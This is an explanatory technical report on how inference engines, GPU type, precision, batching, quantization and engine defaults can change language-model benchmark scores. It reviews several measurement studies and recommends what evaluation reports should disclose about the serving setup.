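# Disclosing the inference engine, hardware, precision and batching behind AI evaluation results

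## What a serving configuration is and how it can change a test score

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores are usually published under the model's name, but the software and chips used to run the model also help produce them. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it can't answer questions until someone loads it into software running on chips.

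The *serving configuration* is the inference engine, hardware, numerical precision and batching used to run a test. An inference engine is software that loads a trained model and generates its output. Numerical precision is the number format used for the model's weights and arithmetic. Batching means processing several requests together in one pass through the model.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 engines that testers could choose from as of January 2026. Of these, 121 run on machines the tester controls, including the well-known vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Another 51 are managed APIs, which run the model for the tester and hide most of the serving configuration. The remaining 28 are routers, which forward each request to one of several providers hosting the model.

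A tester also chooses the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings (how randomly the model picks words) and any agent scaffold that connects the model to tools, but these are not part of the serving configuration. A tester could keep them all fixed, run the same weights on another engine or chip, and still get a different score.

### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a tester uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and the question is how many loaves a baker sold in a day, given 12 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. The testing software wraps the question in the model's chat template, which marks where the user's turn starts and ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number. The engine can already make a difference here. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect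 of Inference* (2026) notes that llama.cpp has its own tokenization code. Some engines also insert an extra start token that the tester didn't request. An *engine default* is a setting that the engine applies unless the tester overrides it.

Next, the engine runs the tokens through the model's layers. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up long lists of the products. It usually runs on GPUs, which are processors with many small cores working in parallel. A routine that carries out one operation on a GPU is called a kernel.

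Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the engine has to split them. vLLM's developers describe two ways to do this. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among the GPUs of one machine, while pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers on different machines. Red Hat's *Tensor Parallelism* describes one form of tensor parallelism in which each GPU computes a partial result and a further step adds these results together. The number of GPUs therefore affects how the engine groups the terms of a sum.

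Inference engines batch requests because a single request leaves much of a GPU idle. Some engines, including vLLM, let new requests join the batch as others finish, so the batch can change size while the model is still generating an answer.

At the end of the pass, the model produces a *logit*, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where z_i is the logit of token *i*, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

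The engine then picks a token. Under *greedy decoding*, which testers request by setting the temperature parameter to zero, it always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Engine defaults can also affect the choice, for example through a repetition penalty that lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. The engine appends the chosen token and runs the model again for the next one. This loop can go on for a long time in models that reason at length before answering. Pape and colleagues allowed such models 32,768 output tokens, compared with 2,048 for ordinary ones.

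When the text ends, a program extracts the final answer, here 36, and compares it with the correct one. Each question is scored one or zero, and the benchmark score is the percentage of ones. One changed answer therefore moves the score more on a small benchmark. The change is 3.33 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about half a point on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

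### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent, and a fixed number of significant bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently. BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but is less precise, with 8 significant bits (7 stored and one implied).

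Eight significant bits are enough to write 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives an exact result halfway between two neighbours, and the usual rounding rule sends it back to 256. Adding another 1 loses that one as well. So in BF16

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

The second order works because the two small numbers add up to a number large enough not to be lost in rounding. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

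| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 256 | (256 + 1) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | about 0.00003 | 258 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 0.25 | 258 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 256 |

More precise formats have the same problem at larger numbers. The same sum goes wrong in FP16 if it starts from 2,048, and in FP32 if it starts from 16,777,216. Small numbers can also give different results when added in a different order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The two results were identical in FP32 but differed in BF16. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, they differed in both formats. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and colleagues added up a list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got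 102 different totals, though the true total was zero.

Real matrix products usually lose less precision than the 256 example, because kernels for 16-bit formats typically keep the running total in FP32, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a note in the documentation of PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library. Some GPUs may round intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this by default for BF16. Even when the running total stays in FP32, the engine generally rounds the final result to BF16 before the next operation, and a tiny difference in the total can change which way it rounds.

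### How batch size and chip type change the order

A kernel divides its additions among the GPU's cores, and the best division depends on how much work there is. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the partial totals. This changes how the same numbers are grouped, as in the BF16 example. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts this explanation for the SGLang engine. PyTorch warns more generally that the first item of a batched matrix product may differ in its bits from the same product computed alone.

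*Batch invariance* means that a request gets the same numerical result regardless of what else is in its batch. Most commonly used kernels lack this property.

Chip type affects results in a similar way. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, trace differences between GPUs to two sources. Engines and the libraries they use select different kernels for each GPU design, and these kernels add numbers in different orders. Tensor cores, the specialised multiplication units in NVIDIA's GPUs, also round internally in ways that vary by generation and that NVIDIA does not document. Cooper and colleagues fed identical inputs to NVIDIA's standard matrix library on three GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100, using seven matrix shapes. The three GPUs did not all return the same bits for any of the seven shapes, even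 though the arithmetic was in FP32. The differences were minute.

Automatic tuning makes a serving configuration harder to specify. Some software times several candidate kernels on the machine it runs on and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on the three GPU types, it chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine, because small fluctuations in timing change the ranking of candidates that are nearly equal in speed.

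*CUBLAS Library*, NVIDIA's manual for its matrix library, guarantees identical bits from run to run only when the GPU architecture, the number of core groups and the software version stay the same. If several streams of work run on the GPU at once, the guarantee holds only if the programmer takes certain precautions.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most of these differences don't change the output. If one token has a probability of 95%, no plausible rounding error will make another token more likely. Rounding errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question that were identical up to a certain word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

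BF16 rounding is coarse enough to close a gap of almost six percentage points. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits lay in that range, the two words were one rounding step apart in the first run and practically tied in the second.

The engine also affects the choice between tokens with exactly the same score. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch picks the token with the lowest ID number, while the engine LMDeploy used a parallel kernel in which the choice depended on hardware timing.

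After the flip, the two runs continue from different text. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a model that has written "have" instead of "know" may set up the problem differently or make a mistake that the other run avoids. Long chains of reasoning are more likely to diverge because they contain more places where a flip can happen. Yuan and colleagues also found that in reasoning models the top two candidates for the next token are often very close in probability.

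Many flips don't change the score, since two differently worded solutions can both arrive at 36 loaves. Others change answers in ways that cancel out in the score. If a change of engine turns five wrong answers right and four right answers wrong on a 100-question test, the score rises by only one point, although at least nine answers changed. For this reason, researchers also report the *disagreement rate*, the share of test items on which two configurations give different answers, whether right or wrong. Pape and colleagues measured score gaps between engines ranging from under 0.1 to 17.2 percentage points.

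### The Thinking Machines Lab demonstration

The clearest demonstration of the batching effect is in the Thinking Machines post. Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. In principle the answers should all have been identical, but they got 80 distinct ones, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

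All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". More differences appeared later in the text. Horace He and colleagues then replaced the kernels with slower, batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

The experiment bears on a disagreement about where the variation comes from. Thinking Machines attributes it to changes in load. As other people's requests come and go, the batch size changes, and so does the grouping of the sums. On this account, a server given exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. A common alternative explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. Yuan and colleagues attribute that order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking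 Machines rejects this explanation for the ordinary running of a language model, because the kernels almost never add numbers in order of arrival. When He and colleagues multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, they got the same bits every time.

The result with the replacement kernels strongly supports this view, at least for that model and set-up. Exceptions include the tie-breaking kernel in LMDeploy and the concurrent streams described in NVIDIA's manual. The difference matters for disclosure because a tester can control and record the batch size but can do little about a race between cores.

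The demonstration used one open-ended prompt, and a grader would accept either birthplace, so it shows that outputs vary but not how often a benchmark result would change. Batch invariance also does not ensure the same results on different types of chip. Cooper and colleagues point out that results from the Thinking Machines kernels still depend on the chip's architecture.

### Engine defaults, quantization and numerical noise

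Two testers can get different scores from what they believe to be the same model, prompt and sampling settings. The serving configuration can cause the difference in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

Because of engine defaults and bugs, a test may not run as the tester intended. Ollama, a popular engine built on llama.cpp, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 unless the tester changed it, and added a start token even in the mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged. Pape and colleagues traced some of their largest score gaps to these two behaviours. A tester who notices them can correct them, but bugs can be harder to spot because the written description may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues described their method as storing the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16, but Cooper and colleagues found that the released code left the last of those layers in FP32.

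*Quantization* means storing or computing a model's numbers in a format with fewer bits than the original, such as 8-bit FP8 or a 4-bit integer format. It saves memory and usually time. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so even with a scaling factor for each group of weights, many weights that differed in the original become equal. The tester is then running an altered model, with the same alteration in every run. Running a model in BF16 is not quantization if the developer released it in BF16.

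*Numerical noise* covers differences that come only from rounding and the order of arithmetic, as in the Feynman experiment. The weights and the procedure are what the tester intended, and no single version of the output is correct. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. One optimization they tested was prefix caching, in which an engine saves its work on the opening of a prompt for reuse and so processes the text in different chunks.

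The noise that an engine adds to a test score need not change from run to run. Pape and colleagues ran each benchmark with twelve random seeds, greedy decoding and one request at a time. Most engines returned exactly the same score on GPQA all twelve times, yet the engines often differed from one another. A tester who gets the same score repeatedly on one engine therefore still can't tell what score another engine would give.

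Other changes can be mistaken for effects of the serving configuration. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model slightly different prompts before and after. Cooper and colleagues found that this could look like a difference between GPUs, so they fixed the date in their experiments.

### What disclosure is for

Developers publish most of their test results in a *model card* or *system card*, a public report on a model. Describing the serving configuration has two purposes, whether the result appears in one of these reports, a research paper or a government testing report.

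One reason to disclose the serving configuration is to let other people reproduce the result. The strictest form is *bitwise reproduction*, in which a second run produces exactly the same numbers, and so the same output. NVIDIA's guarantee applies only if details as specific as the version of the matrix library and the number of core groups on the chip match. Most readers need only a score close enough to the original to confirm it, but *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* identifies undisclosed inference software as an obstacle even to that. Disclosure also makes a *reproduction check* more informative. In this check, a tester reruns a benchmark with a published score to find out whether the model is being served correctly. If the scores differ and the original configuration is unknown, the tester cannot tell a fault in the new set-up from a peculiarity of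 the old one.

The other purpose of disclosure is to let readers estimate how far the score might have moved under another reasonable configuration. This matters most when nobody can repeat the test because the model is served through a managed API or the hardware is unavailable. Suppose one model leads another by three points on AIME'24, or about one question. If the report states that both ran once, in BF16, on the same engine with its defaults overridden, a reader can set aside engine defaults and quantization and ask whether numerical noise could explain the lead. If the report gives only the models' names, the reader must also allow for an unintended repetition penalty or 4-bit weights, which can move a score much further.

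## Which settings matter: measured effects on scores

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how the serving configuration affects scores by varying the engine, hardware, batch size or precision while keeping the model and questions fixed. Engine defaults and heavy quantization caused some of the largest changes. Numerical noise usually shifted scores on large benchmarks by about a point or less, but it could shift the score on a 30-problem benchmark by more than ten points.

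### Six ways to run the same model

Pape and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of engines. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, which runs models directly in PyTorch. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B answer more or less directly, while DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B reason at length first. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

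Pape and colleagues kept everything else the same, including FP16 weights, a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, greedy decoding and single requests. They applied the chat template themselves so that the engines would not format prompts differently. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six scores, each averaged over twelve seeds.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
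|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

On GSM8K, changing the engine made almost no difference to the scores of the three Qwen3 models but a very large difference to those of Llama and DeepSeek. The gaps on GPQA were more even, at roughly 7 to 17 of the 198 questions. Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test for Llama and DeepSeek with sampling at temperature 0.7, and again on NVIDIA L40 GPUs. The gaps stayed about the same size, and the largest grew to 17.2 points on the L40.

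### Where the 16.6 points came from

The DeepSeek model scored 78.47% on GSM8K with transformers, 78.32% with vLLM, and 78.24% with both SGLang and llama.cpp. These four scores differ by at most about three questions out of 1,319. LMDeploy scored 73.54% and Ollama 61.87%, so those two engines account for nearly all of the gap between engines.

LMDeploy had inserted an unrequested start token. When Pape and colleagues removed it, the score rose by 4.70 points to 78.24%, level with SGLang and llama.cpp.

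On Ollama, removing the added start token raised the score by 7.35 points. Switching off the default repetition penalty raised it by 11.67 points, perhaps because step-by-step arithmetic has to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Pape and colleagues tested each correction separately and report no score with both. The gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

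Ollama and transformers gave different answers on 27.37% of the GSM8K questions (over 360), although the score gap corresponds to a net loss of only about 219 correct answers. On GPQA, Ollama's outputs for this model were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference outputs.

Llama 3.1 8B also lost points to Ollama's defaults, but in different proportions. The start token lowered its GSM8K score by 8.34 points and the repetition penalty by only 1.67. Neither default lowered Qwen3 4B's scores. Its template doesn't use a start token, and switching off the penalty left its GSM8K and GPQA scores unchanged. Readers who know that a test used Ollama's defaults therefore can't correct the score by adding a standard amount.

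### What the optimizations did

Pape and colleagues also switched off individual speed optimizations, using the two smaller Qwen3 and Llama models and the DeepSeek model. The optimizations mostly had small effects, which are easier to understand as a number of questions.

Turning off prefix caching changed the GPQA score by two questions or fewer in eleven of the twelve combinations of engine and model. In the twelfth, DeepSeek on Ollama, it raised the score by seven questions, or 3.54 points. The largest GSM8K change was 1.06 points, about 14 questions. CUDA graphs, which let an engine launch a recorded sequence of GPU operations in one go, changed the score by at most three questions on GPQA and two on GSM8K.

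Tie-breaking can also affect scores. When Pape and colleagues patched LMDeploy's kernel to follow PyTorch's fixed tie-breaking rule, DeepSeek lost seven questions on GPQA, Qwen3 4B lost one and Llama's score did not change. The predictable rule lowered two of the three scores, so the highest-scoring configuration is not necessarily the most faithful one.

Even where switching off an optimization left the total unchanged, some individual answers changed.

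### Whether the engine changes who wins

In the study by Pape and colleagues, changing the inference engine rarely changed the ranking of the five models. For 19 of the 20 pairings of an engine with a benchmark, the ranking matched the one from transformers. Most of the models' scores were far apart to begin with.

The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the order of the two models reversed. With transformers, Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek by 35.86% to 33.33%, a difference of five questions. With LMDeploy, DeepSeek led by 35.86% to 35.35%, a difference of one question. Engine effects of this size matter when two models have close scores, as neighbours on a leaderboard usually do.

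There is also no single best engine to standardize on. Transformers had the best average rank, but it was the sole winner in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and vLLM ranks first if GSM8K is excluded. Safety scores vary between engines too. On JailbreakBench, the success rate of attempts to make DeepSeek produce harmful output differed by 8.9 points between engines.

A second comparison supports the finding that the effect depends on the model. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models of about 1 billion parameters through five frameworks and six benchmarks on one consumer GPU. Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched the transformers baseline almost exactly for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, but its scores for Qwen2.5 1.5B differed by an average of 2.5 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this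 to vLLM's kernels, though they reached that explanation by elimination. Readers would need to know the number format to judge the explanation, but the paper calls it FP16 in one place and BF16 in another.

In their most practical result, LangChain, a toolkit that wraps the transformers library, changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points on average, even with the same weights and engine, because it handled the prompt differently. When every framework ran with its own default settings, the choice of framework accounted for roughly 39% of the variability, and sampling noise and differing generation settings accounted for the rest.

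### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) kept the engine, vLLM, fixed and compared twelve configurations: two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The study used greedy decoding on two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

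The paper's best-known result is that accuracy varied by "up to 9%" in BF16. This figure is the standard deviation across the twelve configurations, not the gap between the best and worst, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, where 9.15 percentage points is about 2.7 of the 30 problems. The equally well-known 9,000-token difference in answer length is also a standard deviation, calculated for each question and then averaged.

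| Model (BF16) | AIME'24 score, standard deviation | MATH500 score, standard deviation | AIME'24 answer length, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 119 tokens |

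On the six A100 configurations alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the AIME problems (36.7% to 53.3%). In FP32 it solved 13 every time, which is why Yuan and colleagues recommend higher precision for single greedy runs.

The 9-point figure is a poor guide to benchmarks in general. The hardware produced about as much variation as an independent 45% chance of solving each of the 30 problems would, which is a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only about one point, or five problems, even though the text of nearly all its answers diverged somewhere.

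Averaging repeated attempts also shrinks the effect. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, this model's standard deviation across the six A100 configurations fell to 1.72 points. With 64 attempts it was 0.37. FP32 gave 0.74 in the same test, so ordinary sampling noise was probably hiding any effect of the hardware.

The three hardware settings are harder to rank by importance. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the answers diverged. It varied more with smaller batches than with larger ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards. Four GPUs gave more variation than two on the L40S, but not reliably on the A100. These patterns did not carry over to the scores, where they saw no clear trend. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, scores varied most at the largest batch size.

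Pape and colleagues found much smaller hardware effects on GSM8K. Moving from the H100 to the L40 changed Llama's and DeepSeek's scores by at most one point on any engine, and raising the batch size from one to four changed them by at most about half a point. GSM8K has 44 times as many questions as AIME'24, and FP16 is more precise than BF16, so one would expect smaller effects.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in a batch of 50, in BF16, and found that the most probable next token changed for 1.0% of them. The comparison covered only one token per prompt, while a reasoning model may choose thousands for each answer.

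These results apply to models that write one token at a time. Diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps, may behave differently. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, tested one on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. An average of 12.4% of items switched between right and wrong when the batch size changed, compared with 0.9% when the precision format changed and 0.5% when the number of GPUs changed.

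### Quantization

Eight-bit formats usually lower scores only a little, three-bit formats lower them a lot, and the effect of four-bit formats depends on what the engine stores or computes in four bits.

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on AIME problems, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. They quantized either the weights alone, the cache that stores earlier tokens, or the weights together with the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes. With the best available methods, 8-bit weights and activations preserved accuracy, and 4-bit weights alone generally lowered it by a point or less. The exception was the smallest model, whose average over the five benchmarks fell by 1.36 points with 4-bit weights and by at least 10.65 with 3-bit weights. Accuracy fell up to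 four times as much on hard benchmarks such as AIME as on easy ones such as GSM8K.

A later experiment shows how noisy such comparisons can be. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a five-benchmark average of 63.5% for a Qwen-based 7B model in BF16, 62.2% with the 4-bit method AWQ, and 65.2% with another 4-bit method, GPTQ. GPTQ is unlikely to have improved the model, because most of its apparent gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 50.0% to 58.1%, a difference of 16 questions. The 3-bit versions averaged 56.0% and 57.3%, a drop too large to dismiss as noise.

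Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) provide the best direct comparison of quantization with the other settings in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two Cloudflare decision models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which pick one option from a fixed list and write no explanation. They ran the same 2,400 questions on one NVIDIA GB10 machine, changed one thing at a time and counted the decisions that changed.

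| What changed | 9B model: changed decisions | 27B model: changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, from transformers to llama.cpp or vLLM, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for some of the model's layers | 10 | 14 |
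| BF16 to 8-bit Q8_0 (llama.cpp) | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 to FP8 (vLLM) | 51 | 39 |
| BF16 to 4-bit Q4_K_M (llama.cpp) | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to 4-bit NVFP4 (vLLM) | 139 | 136 |

FP8 changed more decisions than a restart did, and a new engine changed fewer than 8-bit quantization did. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted otherwise in both cases. The 4-bit formats changed clearly more decisions than any source of noise did.

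The effect of the engine change looks tiny here compared with the gaps that Pape and colleagues found, but the two tests involve very different tasks. A decision model makes a single choice, so it produces no long answer in which a small difference can grow or a repetition penalty can take effect.

Most written descriptions of a setup would miss two of the effects in the table. The first is restarting vLLM with identical settings, which changed up to 22 decisions in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third copy of the 27B model in that format, it differed from one earlier copy on 22 decisions and from the other on 4, and they have not established why. The second is the choice of kernel in transformers, which picks one of three implementations of certain layers depending on which packages are installed. The version they used didn't report which one had run.

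Changed decisions did not always lower the score much. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version of the 27B model changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the model got six fewer questions right, a drop of 0.02 points. NVFP4 lowered the same model's accuracy by 0.65 points and the 9B model's by 0.95. Both formats are 4-bit, so "4-bit" alone is too vague a description. FP8 lowered accuracy by 0.11 and 0.20 points, which is close to the common view that it is "effectively lossless". *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that this finding rests on simple differences between average scores.

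In some newer models that use linear attention, the precision of the recurrent state matters far more. This state is a running summary of the text, which the model updates as it processes input and generates output. In *LeapQuant* (2026), storing the state in BF16 instead of FP32 lowered one model's AIME score from 92.2% to 76.7% and its score on HMMT, another mathematics competition, from 93.3% to 76.6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 87.0% to 86.8%. A report that gives only the precision of the weights omits this setting.

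Quantization can also make a result depend more on the batch. Some FP8 set-ups calculate a single scaling factor for all the activations in a batch. According to *Detent* (2026), which presents a method for making engines batch-invariant, this means one user's request can affect how the engine rounds the activations for another's.

### What nobody has measured well

The largest model in the engine comparisons had 30 billion parameters, and the largest in Yuan and colleagues' hardware experiments had 8 billion. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion, but only for quantization. *Detent* shows that the underlying mechanism still operates at that size. In each of its eight test deployments, including Llama 3.1 70B split across eight GPUs, the unmodified engine produced different bits under 8 to 16 of the test conditions. But different bits don't show how much a benchmark score would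 change.

Larger models do not necessarily give steadier results. They may be more confident in their answers and so have fewer near-ties, but they also need more GPUs, which regroups more sums. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's experiment, changing the engine, batch size and kernel altered more decisions in the 27B model than in the 9B one. They tested only two models from one family and declined to extrapolate.

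Production load is also largely unexplored. Pape and colleagues sent one request at a time, or four in a side test, and Yuan and colleagues used fixed batch sizes of up to 32. *Flide* (2026) compared answers with 64 simultaneous clients and with a single client, on models of up to 31 billion parameters. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that up to 3.2% of the answers to single-choice questions changed in vLLM on one GPU. A commercial service spreads traffic over many machines and may change its software during a long evaluation, and none of these experiments isolates how either affects a score.

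Agents may be more sensitive because they take many steps and reuse earlier text. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Patodiya in which reusing a prefix cache made repeated runs diverge in 37.4% of agent episodes at 16-bit precision and 82.5% with Q4_K_M. Without that reuse, every run repeated exactly. All the engine and hardware comparisons above used NVIDIA GPUs, so they don't cover other chips. Pape and colleagues also left out TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, because its software conflicted with the other engines they tested.

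### The settings in order of effect

The table below ranks settings by their largest reliable effect on a score. The order of neighbouring rows is uncertain because the experiments used different models and benchmarks. The engine comes first because it combines many defaults, kernels and optimizations, several of which have their own rows. Restarts come last because the evidence for them is of changed decisions rather than changed scores.

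| Setting | Measured change in score | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine with its defaults left on | Up to 17.2 points on GSM8K, under 0.1 for another model | Depends on engine and model | Pape and colleagues |
| Recurrent state in BF16 instead of FP32 (linear-attention models) | 16.7 points on HMMT, 0.2 on MMLU | Down | *LeapQuant* |
| 3-bit weights | 10.7 to 16.6 points for a 1.5B model, 6.2 to 7.5 for a 7B model | Down | Liu and colleagues; *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* |
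| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | Up to 11.7 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on GPQA | Down or none | Pape and colleagues |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size together, in BF16 with one greedy run | Standard deviation up to 9.2 points on AIME'24, 0.8 to 1.6 on MATH500 | Either | Yuan and colleagues |
| Added start token | Up to 8.3 points on GSM8K, 4.6 on GPQA | Down or none | Pape and colleagues |
| Prefix caching | Up to 3.5 points on GPQA, 1.1 on GSM8K | Either | Pape and colleagues |
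| Tie-breaking rule | Up to 3.5 points on GPQA, 0.5 on GSM8K | Either | Pape and colleagues |
| CUDA graphs | Up to 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.2 on GSM8K | Either | Pape and colleagues |
| 4-bit formats, with a good method | Usually about 1 point or less, more for very small models | Usually down | Liu and colleagues; Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| GPU type alone, in FP16 | Up to 1.0 point on GSM8K | Either | Pape and colleagues |
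| Batch size of 4 instead of 1, in FP16 | Up to 0.5 points on GSM8K | Either | Pape and colleagues |
| 8-bit formats, with a good method | 0 to 0.2 points on 31,275 decisions | Slightly down | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Restart with identical settings | No score reported; 0 to 0.92% of decisions changed | Unknown | Blagojevich and Sunderland |

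## What to write in the report, setting by setting

How much a tester can disclose depends on who runs the model. Testers who host it themselves can look up nearly the whole serving configuration. Those who use a managed API can look up very little of it, and those who use a router may not even know which company ran the model. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend a different disclosure for each case.

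| Who runs the model | What Pape and colleagues ask testers to report |
|---|---|
| The tester | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the chat template, relevant optimization settings, and where possible a container or a pinned list of software versions |
| A managed API | The company providing the service, the model's full identifier, the date of the test, every parameter sent with the requests, and any revision number or system fingerprint that the service returns |
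| A router | Router and API version, routing policy, provider and model chosen for each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

They also advise testers to fix the configuration before the test begins. No engine gives the best score on every model and benchmark, so a tester who tried several and kept the best result could raise a score without improving the model. Pape and colleagues found no evidence that researchers do this on purpose. Readers can rule out such selection only if the tester states which other configurations they tried.

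### Self-hosted models: the engine and the model file

The tester should give the engine's exact version along with its name, such as vLLM 0.10.2, because defaults, kernels and bugs change between releases. If they compiled the engine from its development code, they should give the commit, which identifies one saved state of that code. Without the version or commit, a reader who gets a different score can't tell whether a newer release or a different machine caused the difference.

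Readers can also match a version number to the wrong program. Pape and colleagues give two for Ollama, 0.13.5 for the engine and 0.6.1 for the Python package. A reader who saw only the second could mistake it for version 0.6.1 of the engine, a much older release. The reader might notice that this release came out long before the test, but it is safer for the tester to name the program with each number.

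A model's name is just as ambiguous, because developers can replace the weights, tokenizer or chat template in an online repository without renaming the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, lists outdated chat templates among the reasons one model scores differently on different hosts. llama.cpp and Ollama add to the ambiguity because they use their own file format, GGUF, and anyone can publish a converted model.

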